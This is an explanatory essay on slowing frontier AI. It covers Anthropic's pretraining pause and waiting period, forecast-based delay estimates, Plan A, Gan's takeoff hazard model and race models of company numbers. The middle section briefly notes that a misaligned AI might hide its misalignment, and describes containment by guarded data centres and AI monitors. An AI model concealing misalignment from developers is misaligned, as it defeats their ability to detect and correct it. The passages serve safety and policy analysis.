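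Post-training can also continue while pretraining is paused. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies agree to limit how well their pretrained models predict text. They thought it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that can take over AI research. If so, developers may not need the further pretraining that a pause delays. They also warned that companies would keep discovering better methods during the limit and could catch up very quickly once it ended. The same could happen on a smaller scale after a six-week delay.

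It is also unclear how much delay the pause caused. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway, in which case the true shift could be close to zero. Another commenter thought that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't check whether the pause changed Anthropic's schedule without knowing its earlier plans. A third commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow the company more than the training delay does.

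Rivals limit the effect further. Suppose that Anthropic would have built the first dangerous model 10 days before its nearest competitor, and a decision delays Anthropic by 42 days. The competitor now builds one first, so the decision delays the first dangerous model by only 10 days. If the competitor was already ahead, the decision doesn't delay the first dangerous model at all.

If one company slows down, its rivals may not carry on at the same speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, so a slower leader might slow the others too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues similarly that if American companies had less capable models, Chinese companies would have less to steal and weaker models to use in training their own.

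### Why a two-week wait can do more

Anthropic also said it would try out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Lifland estimated the effect on two milestones. The first is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which is as good at AI research as the best humans and can fully automate it. The second is a *top-expert-dominating AI*, which can automate nearly all white-collar work and is much closer to transformative AI. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

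| Waiting period | Delay to superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The 14-day wait is a third as long as the training delay but has several times the effect if the company keeps it up throughout *takeoff*, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. This is because the training delay happens only once, while the wait applies to every new model, and each model that reaches researchers late delays the next one.

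How much this matters depends on how fast the models are improving. If AI doubles the speed of research every 26 weeks, researchers who have to use a two-week-old model work at about 95 per cent of the speed that the newest one would allow. If AI doubles it every 6 weeks, they work at only 79 per cent. Researchers therefore lose more time to the wait as takeoff speeds up, which helps explain why the later milestones in the table move further than the superhuman AI researcher milestone does.

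The mathematician Olle Häggström made a simpler estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, and multiplied six by a 14-day wait for each generation to get 84 days. This calculation assumes that research stops during each wait, and Häggström intended the figure to be generous. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half as long because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest.

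The estimates in the table are probably too high for a real rule. For the 60 to 90 day period, Lifland assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he called generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might be able to use a series of minor upgrades straight away. Anthropic has also described its own 14-day wait as an experiment, and may not keep it throughout takeoff.

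A measure that diverts resources from research can have a much larger effect. Larsen and Dean argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that any real slowdown has to reduce the inputs to AI development, such as computing power or labour, or make developers use them less efficiently. They propose that companies use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power to make AI more capable. The company in their worked example uses 64 per cent, so it would have to cut that share by more than three quarters. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

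In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) found that a cap on AI R&D compute slows progress at once, while a delay before researchers may use new models has more of its effect later. They favoured combining the two.

These figures agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they all come from the AI Futures Project's forecasters or their model. The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers, because even without a detailed model we can see that a single pause in one part of development will do less than a permanent restriction on most of it. Whether the pause moved the date by 3 days or 10 depends on how much researchers would have gained from having the new model six weeks sooner, which outsiders can only guess.

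### Why forecasts cannot show the shift

Published forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive are uncertain by far more than any plausible effect of Anthropic's decision. If forecasters gave later dates after the company announced it, that would be weak evidence that the decision had caused a delay.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They had brought their dates forward after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past.

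If a more sceptical forecaster expects the same milestone in 2045, a shift of 2 to 3 days is less than a two-thousandth of the gap between the two forecast dates, so nobody could detect it by comparing them.

One group's forecasts also move too much from month to month to show the effect of a single decision. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. The forecast is for an AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The date moved partly because new models had done well and a revised version of a test showed faster progress. Kokotajlo had also shortened the programming task such an AI would have to manage, from one that takes a person three years to one that takes a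 year. This change in his opinion of what full automation requires moved the forecast by itself, without any developer having sped up.

To estimate a shift, a forecaster has to estimate two dates at the same time, one with the decision and one without it, and compare them. Lifland's estimates do this within a single model. If the model is wrong about how quickly chips will improve, for example, the error affects both dates and mostly cancels when we subtract one from the other. Forecasters can therefore estimate a shift of a few days even if they don't know the date itself to within several years.

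Mistakes about the decision's own effects do not cancel in this way. If the model gives too little weight to pretraining or wrongly predicts how rivals will respond, the error directly affects the estimated shift. The estimate also depends on the future the forecaster expects. The AI Futures Project pointed out that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would expect a rule against using the newest models for research to have less effect. They might therefore estimate that Anthropic's two-week wait had a much smaller effect than the shift of about a month that Lifland estimated.

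## Whether later arrival is safer

Even a correct estimate of how much a decision shifted the arrival of transformative AI doesn't show whether the decision helped or did harm. A month's delay counts in favour of the people who caused it if later arrival is safer, and against them if later arrival is more dangerous.

### The case for delay

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, describes a much longer delay than Anthropic's. In it, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and it arrives in 2040. The group calls this Plan A and recommends it without predicting that it will happen. Inspectors from both countries check the data centres where companies train AI, and the companies publish their research. AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s, when both countries pause development at about the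 level of the best human experts. Those AIs then spend years on alignment research before anyone builds something much more capable.

A delay like this makes AI safer only if researchers learn more about safety as time passes, that knowledge grows faster than AI capabilities, and researchers use the time well.

People disagree about how much extra time would help. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued that a few months would not be nearly enough to solve alignment. A misaligned AI that understood its situation might hide its misalignment, so developers can't rely on waiting for failures and fixing them. They may also have to stop and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks that even a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone. He puts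 his hope in a huge number of trustworthy AI researchers who think 100 times faster than people. If he is right, a year of delay would help much more once such AIs exist than it would have in 2015.

Gaining safety knowledge is not enough if AI becomes more dangerous just as quickly. Suppose that safety knowledge and capability each grow by 10 units a year, and a rule halves the growth of capability. If safety research continues at the same rate, it gains 10 units for every 5 of capability. But safety researchers need capable models to study and use in their work, so their progress might slow to 7 units a year. That is still more safety knowledge for each unit of capability than they would gain without the rule. The delay fails to help only if safety research slows as much as capability does.

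Plan A tries to avoid that problem by pausing at a level where AI is very useful but people can still contain it. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The AIs stay in guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that stealing a model over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander says none of this would contain a superintelligence, so the pause has to come before one is built.

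The weakest premise is probably that people will use the time well. A company that has to stop training new models may use its computing power to serve more customers with its old ones. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies use at least 25 per cent of their computing power for safety research and publish the results. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, but a company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would have to publish it, where competitors could use it.

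Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reaction appears in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that even Plan A's decade would be used well. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and ignore warnings that they should stop. This supports a complete shutdown, not going faster. Kokotajlo is not very confident either, and gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A.

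### Spare computing power

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, argues that a pause could make later progress dangerously abrupt. Plan A holds back software but lets companies keep building data centres, so computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement then collapses, anyone who starts racing has far more chips than they would have had in 2030. They can also use the more powerful training methods that researchers discovered during the pause but the agreement prohibited.

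The size of the effect depends on how much faster AI research goes with more computing power. Davidson cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times as fast. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed about 3 times. The table applies both figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Year the agreement collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length if tenfold growth gives 5 times the speed | Length if it gives 3 times the speed |
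|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | about 2 weeks | about 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 14 hours | 4 to 5 days |

Even on the gentler estimate, nobody would have much time to respond. Plan A would therefore make the new data centres easy to destroy. Each country would have switches to disable the other's, and as a cruder safeguard, America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement failed, both sides would lose the new chips and return to roughly where they started.

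Davidson doubts that countries would go through with destroying each other's data centres if one of them cheated. If China caught America cheating and destroyed its data centres, China would lose its own too, along with much of its economy. It could keep both by joining the race instead. Kokotajlo partly answers this by arguing that in a serious conflict each country could easily seize the data centres near its borders, so the owners would wreck their own chips first. That might work in a crisis that both sides recognise, but it is less convincing for a secret project that needs only a few days.

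Another way to avoid the problem is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. Davidson leans towards starting this way, because a country would find it far easier to add chips later than to agree to destroy them. But progress from better software may be more dangerous than progress from more chips. With plenty of chips, developers can run large models that reason in readable text, and don't need smaller models whose reasoning people can't follow.

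The strength of this objection depends on how great the danger would be without a pause. As Davidson points out, if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if the risk was 10 per cent because a shortage of chips would have kept progress gradual, removing the shortage could do great harm. The objection is also weak for very short delays. Anthropic's pause moved the date by roughly three days, and if computing power doubles every six months, it grows by only about 1 per cent in that time.

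### Less careful developers catching up

A delay that affects only some developers gives the others a chance to overtake them. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he wants to slow development enough to handle the technology safely. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly warns that strict rules could drive development to places with less oversight.

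An invented example shows how large this risk has to be. A careful company is about to build transformative AI with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. By waiting, it can cut that to 8 per cent, but a rival with a 20 per cent chance might get there first. If the probability of that is one in six, the overall risk is still 10 per cent:

8 + (1/6 × 12) = 10

Waiting helps if the rival is less likely than that to overtake, and does harm if it is more likely.

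The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that America was 4 to 8 months ahead of China. It also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped, because China learns so much from American models. America could therefore slow down and speed up again if China got close. It could also use the time to protect its models from theft. A country that races ahead with poor security may build a superhuman AI and lose it to a rival almost immediately, so slowing down could even leave that country with a larger lead.

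This is a decent reply for a delay of several months, but a long agreement raises a different worry. Under Plan A, China nearly catches up in computing power and gets access to everyone's published methods. Davidson thinks that if the agreement then collapsed, China might win the race, which could lead to a single global dictator. He still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

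The agreement could also become harder to enforce. Alexander cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Inspectors might miss about 1.5 per cent of the world's chips, which the AI Futures Project thinks would be enough for a secret intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. And if training keeps getting cheaper, a university laboratory might eventually be able to build a dangerous AI. These are reasons to plan for a decade or two of delay rather than fifty years.

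### Lost benefits and other dangers

Delaying AI also delays whatever good it would do. Amodei went into the field because he hoped AI would speed up the treatment of disease, and during a delay people could die of diseases that it would have helped cure. Plan A would avoid much of this harm, because it slows only the most advanced AI. In its scenario, AI is as good as the best human professionals by 2035, and economies grow so fast that governments limit them to doubling once a year. Those figures may be far too optimistic, but people could benefit greatly from AI without superintelligence.

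Alexander adds that a sufficiently advanced AI might prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Each year of delay may make AI a little safer, but it also leaves the world without that protection for another year. At some point the lost protection outweighs the added safety, though Alexander thinks this would take decades.

Someone who doubts that superintelligence is close would expect Plan A to have nearly all of these drawbacks without its main benefit. thezvi expects superintelligence soon, but accepts that such a person should oppose Plan A.

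### Gan's model of danger during takeoff

Delay also gives dangerous systems already in use more time to cause a catastrophe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a model to weigh this danger against the benefits of safety research. The model is mainly about how competition between companies affects their speed, but its single-developer case shows when delay reduces risk.

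The model starts when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Capability, written F, rises from 0 to 1 between these points. At full speed the rise takes 18 months. Because progress accelerates, the first half of the scale takes 15 months and the second half takes 3.

Safety knowledge, S, grows by a fixed amount each month and makes everything afterwards less dangerous. The *hazard* is the rate at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred:

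$$\text{hazard} = \left[\,h(F) + k(F) \times \text{speed of progress}\,\right] \times e^{-S}$$

The first term, h(F), is the *state hazard*, the danger of having an AI of a certain capability in use. It lasts as long as the system is in use, even if nobody is building a better one. The second term is the *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet. Going slower lets developers take each step with more safety knowledge, though it doesn't reduce the number of steps.

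Adding up the hazard over all the months gives the *cumulative hazard*, H. The probability of catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 per cent. In Gan's main case, full speed has a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, or a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

### The value of a month

Gan defines the *value of a month* as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard:

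value of a month = hazard removed by extra knowledge − hazard added by extra exposure

Suppose the developer stops improving its AI for a month at the very start and continues its safety research. In Gan's main case, safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, which cuts all the hazard still ahead by about 8.25 per cent. With 1.386 ahead, the month removes

1.386 × 0.0825 = 0.114

The pause therefore reduces risk only if the extra month of exposure adds less than 0.114. At the start, the extra month adds only about 0.002 because the systems are still fairly weak, so pausing then lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 72 per cent.

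The same pause is much less useful later. Gan doesn't report the figures below, but they follow from the model's equations if computing power stays the same during the pause.

| When the one-month pause begins | Hazard still ahead | Removed by knowledge | Added by exposure | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.386 | 0.114 | 0.002 | +0.112 |
| Halfway up the capability scale (month 15) | 1.040 | 0.086 | 0.051 | +0.035 |
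| One month before the end (month 17) | 0.659 | 0.054 | 0.176 | −0.121 |

By month 17, the pause does more harm than good. Most of the steps are over, so there is less danger left for new knowledge to reduce, and the developer spends the extra month with a very dangerous system in use. A longer pause at that point would be worse. In this model, a pause of any length reduces risk only if

monthly growth in safety knowledge × hazard still ahead > current state hazard per month

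This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project, which argues that time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when going too fast is riskiest and smarter AIs can help with safety research. The two disagree because in Gan's main case, safety knowledge grows no faster in month 17 than in month 1. If smarter AIs made it grow more than about 3.2 times as fast during the pause, a pause in month 17 would reduce risk too. It would also reduce risk if the developer took the dangerous system out of use and that cut exposure by more than about two thirds. A late pause could be the best kind or the worst, depending on what the developer does during it.

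Gan's own calculations are about a developer that goes slightly slower throughout, not one that stops for a month. At full speed, each month of delay gained this way removes 0.108 of hazard through knowledge and adds 0.026 through exposure, a net reduction of about 0.083. If the takeoff lasted only 9 months but was just as dangerous overall, each month would be more dangerous. Knowledge would remove about the same amount of hazard, but exposure would add 0.064, leaving a net reduction of about 0.046.

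If researchers learn nothing about safety, an extra month of takeoff has negative value however fast the developer goes, because slowing down only adds exposure. Its value is also negative if AI is equally dangerous at every level of capability and training a stronger one adds no danger. Researchers may still be learning in that case, but they would have learned just as much by any given date at full speed, so a slower takeoff only prolongs the danger.

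### Where the numbers come from

Gan calls the main case illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain and gives the numbers "for the sake of example". In that example, independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it, which cuts the probability of catastrophe to about 40 per cent. Gan assumes a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect, and sets the rate of safety learning at 0.086 a month to produce it.

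The model therefore can't be evidence that delay works, because Gan set its growth rate for safety knowledge by assuming that a year's delay works very well. If a year's pause at the start cut the risk only from 75 to 65 per cent, that rate would be about 0.025 a month. A pause at the start would still help, but one halfway up the scale would now do harm, because a pause there helps only if the rate is at least 0.051.

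Gan also assumes that state hazard and step hazard each account for half of the danger at full speed, and that three quarters of the total comes in the second half of the capability scale. Another assumption is that the danger ends when takeoff does, perhaps because a highly capable AI that is still under control can help to align later ones. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe instead of 75, the value of a month falls from 0.083 to 0.017. That is still positive, but much less harm from a rival or a collapsed agreement would outweigh it.

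### From a timeline shift to a sign

A timeline shift fails two of the conditions for using a proxy in place of the final outcome. A longer delay is not always safer than a shorter one, and two delays of the same length can have different side effects. For example, an agreement that slows every developer by six months might reduce risk, while a rule that causes an equally long delay for only the most careful developer might increase it.

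When decisions were made long before takeoff, such as those in the early work on large language models, the systems were weak and posed little risk. But researchers also had much less to study, so an extra year then may have taught them little about the systems that matter now. If Paul Christiano is right that holding back training with human feedback would have led to faster and more abrupt change later, some early delays would have done harm. Showing that a decision in 2018 brought transformative AI a year closer doesn't establish how much safety research would have been done in the lost year.

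The reason for a delay also matters. Kokotajlo distinguishes measures that simply slow progress from safety rules that slow it as a side effect. A rule that made developers test their models more thoroughly might delay arrival by a week and prevent a catastrophe, but most of its benefit would come from the testing.

The same could be true of Anthropic's training delay. Gan's main case implies that the probability of catastrophe would fall by about 0.3 percentage points if every developer lost three days at the start of takeoff. Anthropic delayed only itself, so the later date alone probably reduces the risk by less. But the company said it wanted the six weeks for security and alignment. If that work prevents the theft of a dangerous model, the decision could do far more good than a three-day shift suggests, but if the work achieves little, nearly all the benefit comes from the shift.

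## How many companies are building frontier AI

A delay at one company helps less if several others are ready to overtake it. People who worry about an AI race therefore often count the companies near the frontier and hope there are few. By this measure, a merger looks like a good decision, and leaving one developer to found another looks like a bad one.

### Three companies, five or nine

The number of companies building frontier AI depends on the criteria used to count them. The summer 2026 AI Safety Index covered nine companies. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, although Nvidia mainly makes chips. In November, Gan modelled a race between three companies, following an example by the AI Futures Project.

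One simple rule is to count every developer whose best model is within a certain number of months of the leader's. The cut-off can change the count. If China is 4 to 8 months behind, as the AI Futures Project estimated, a three-month limit excludes every Chinese company, while a twelve-month limit includes the best of them.

A head count also treats a small company as the equal of a giant. Economists often weight companies by market share instead:

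effective number of companies = 1 / (sum of the squared market shares)

If six companies have 40, 30, 15, 5, 5 and 5 per cent of sales, the effective number of companies is about 3.6. But sales only reflect products already released, and a company may have a much stronger model in private. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that can observe a rival's new capabilities only after a delay. Shares of computing power would be more useful than shares of sales, though harder for outsiders to measure.

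A third option is to measure the gap between first and second place, since a company with a long lead has time to be careful. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) describes an increasingly crowded frontier, where developers improve most in the areas where they lag but keep their own strengths. The overall gap may therefore be small even if one company is well ahead in a very important area, such as automating AI research.

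These measures can move in opposite directions. If the second- and third-place companies merge and pool their chips, the number of companies falls by one, but the leader has a stronger competitor close behind.

### Two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why the gap matters. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a *capability*, c, which is how quickly it could build the AI without precautions, and chooses a level of *safety*, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60 per cent chance of causing one.

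A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e stands for *enmity*. When e is 0, teams don't mind losing to a team that builds safe AI, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know these values. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the other team could win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to it, while losing would be worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it would cut its safety and overtake. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.4. The other team would then need a safety level below 0.2 to win, and losing is also worth 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The leader wins, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

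In general, if Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, its safety level is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e} \quad \text{(or 1, if } \Delta \text{ is larger than } e\text{)}.$$

With an advantage of 0.5 or more, the leader in this example could be completely safe.

More teams make the race more dangerous here because they tend to shrink the leader's advantage. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1). If μ is no larger than e, the average probability of disaster is therefore

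$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}.$$

When μ and e are both 1, this comes to 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

The result also depends on what the teams know. The table uses the model's formulas with enmity set to 0.5. A higher μ means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
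|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Teams then take risks only if they are weak, and with five teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two once μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5 per cent. The formulas also imply that a third team can lower the risk even when μ is small, if enmity is below one seventh, though Armstrong and colleagues don't mention this exception.

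Today's companies publish test results and can try each other's products, so they are probably closest to the bottom row, where more teams mean more danger. But they keep their newest AI systems private, and they can change their safety policies during the race, whereas teams in the model choose only once.

Risk in this model depends on enmity as well as the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to companies that promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If both teams in the example above pledged half, and valued the chosen causes as much as their own success, enmity would in effect fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The leader could then double its safety level to 0.8, which would cut the risk from 60 per cent to 20 per cent without removing a competitor.

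### Dividing the same resources among more companies

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a company more likely to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Safety work slows the company down but lowers the *conditional risk*, the probability of catastrophe once somebody has built AGI.

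In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies makes the industry faster and more dangerous. In an invented example, two companies with 6 units each might put half into speed, for a total of 6 units on speed and 6 on safety. Four companies with 3 units each might put two thirds into speed because each has more rivals to beat, for a total of 8 units on speed and 4 on safety.

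As companies join, the conditional risk can become so high that even the winner expects to lose by building AGI. Let W be the value of winning safely, L the loss from a catastrophe and d the conditional risk. A simple way to write the expected value of winning is

$$(1-d)\,W - d\,L.$$

If W is 1 and L is 4, winning has a positive value for a company only if the risk is below 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, winning is worth −0.5. Losing to a rival that builds AGI with the same risk is worth −1.2, because the company still suffers any catastrophe but gets no prize. The company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be the winner. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, gives the same explanation in UChicago Harris (2026).

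The company suffers the loss from a catastrophe whether it wins or loses, so that loss cancels out when it compares the two outcomes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the loss similarly cancels out in companies' decisions about when to deploy AI, so a worse potential catastrophe does nothing to deter them.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the conditional risk if there are fewer companies than the number at which the value of winning turns negative, but raises that risk if there are more. A company that expects to gain from AGI has a reason to spend some of the extra resources on making its success safe, while one that is racing mainly because others are will presumably spend more of them on keeping up. Restricting chips might therefore make a race between ten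 companies safer but a race between two more dangerous.

A crowded race can also make companies more willing to stop together. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* analyses a two-player race. With the numbers above, if the risk is below 20 per cent, each player gains by building AI even if the other stops. Above 20 per cent, each would rather stop if the other does too. This may be one reason company leaders call for rules that bind everyone while spending billions to go faster. With more companies, though, it is harder to be sure that all of them have stopped.

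### When two companies are the worst number

One of the three economists had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of developers a year earlier. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), each developer decides how much to restrict its AI. Fewer restrictions make the AI more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. A single developer would stay within the range it knows to be safe. Developers are most reckless when there are two of them, and each additional developer makes the race safer.

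In the worked example, the probability of catastrophe with N developers is

$$P = \left[\,1 + \frac{N^2}{N-1} \times \frac{1 + v/N}{\alpha v}\,\right]^{-1},$$

where v is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α is how strongly the market favours the most powerful AI. If v is 0.1 and α is 30, the risk is 42 per cent with two developers, 32 per cent with five and 21 per cent with ten. With more rivals, a developer that removes a few restrictions gains less, because it is less likely to beat all of them, but a catastrophe costs it about as much as before.

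This result assumes that every developer's AI has the same unknown danger point, so ten equally unrestricted AIs are no more dangerous than one. If each AI had its own chance of going wrong, every extra company would add a danger that the formula leaves out. The model also has another equilibrium, for any number of developers, in which each drops every restriction because the others have.

Extra companies can also slow a race in another way. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may hold back a new system to learn from a rival's experience first. They also find that companies are more likely to rush if their technologies are similar.

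### Gan's results on numbers and openness

Gan gives figures for each number of companies, using the model of danger during takeoff described earlier. A company accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle:

$$\text{hurdle} = N r + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

Here r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's chance of winning, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. The hurdle rises with N because each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and because it has more rivals from whom it could take the prize.

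| Companies | Hurdle (per month) | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan chose κ to make three companies spend half their computing power on capabilities, so the exact figures are only illustrative. Gan also assumes that each new company has its own full set of chips, and that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. When Gan drops the second assumption and lets each company add its own danger, companies beyond the third can make the others slightly less eager to race, because the prize matters less to each of them. The total risk still rises with each added company, from one to five.

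The strength of the competition matters about as much as the number of competitors. If a head start were half as valuable, the probability of catastrophe with three companies would be 49 per cent, a little lower than with two companies competing at full strength. The common rule reduces risk far more, and it doesn't require any company to close.

Gan also considers what would happen if every company immediately published its discoveries about making AI more capable. All the companies would then be working from the same technology, so a company that sped up would speed up the others equally and gain no lead. It would also have to take all of the added danger into account. In the model, the companies therefore slow down to the same pace as under the common rule.

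*Racing to the Precipice* implies nearly the opposite. In its model, teams with equal capabilities have no safety margin, because any of them can win by taking slightly fewer precautions. The companies in Gan's model can't do this, because they all reach each milestone together and their spending on safety is fixed. If companies shared their methods but could still get ahead by testing less or training sooner, openness would make the race closer without removing the reason to win it. Gan also points out that real publication comes with delays, that companies would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

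### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that companies respond to competition in a calculated way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 338 people online and paired them to play rival companies.

In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. Each player got 1 point if both chose safe development and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe player got 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points.

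A winner could still lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had acted unsafely, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had acted unsafely in half of the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum was 60 or 90 per cent, and those who liked taking risks in a separate test were no more likely to choose it. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

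The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. But this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded players' first choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated odds of an unsafe choice rose with their lead.

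The experiment can't show whether having more companies increases the danger, because every race had two players. An unsafe player also didn't put anyone else at risk. The experiment does offer some evidence that people copy a reckless rival. If they do, how a new company behaves may matter more than the increase in the number of companies.

### The case against having one company

If very few companies built frontier AI, a few people would have a great deal of power. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, argues that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each sincerely believe that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. Cowen would like those three companies, Google and Meta to "roughly tie for first place". In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a tie is the most dangerous result possible, but the model doesn't include the danger that a winner will abuse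 its power.

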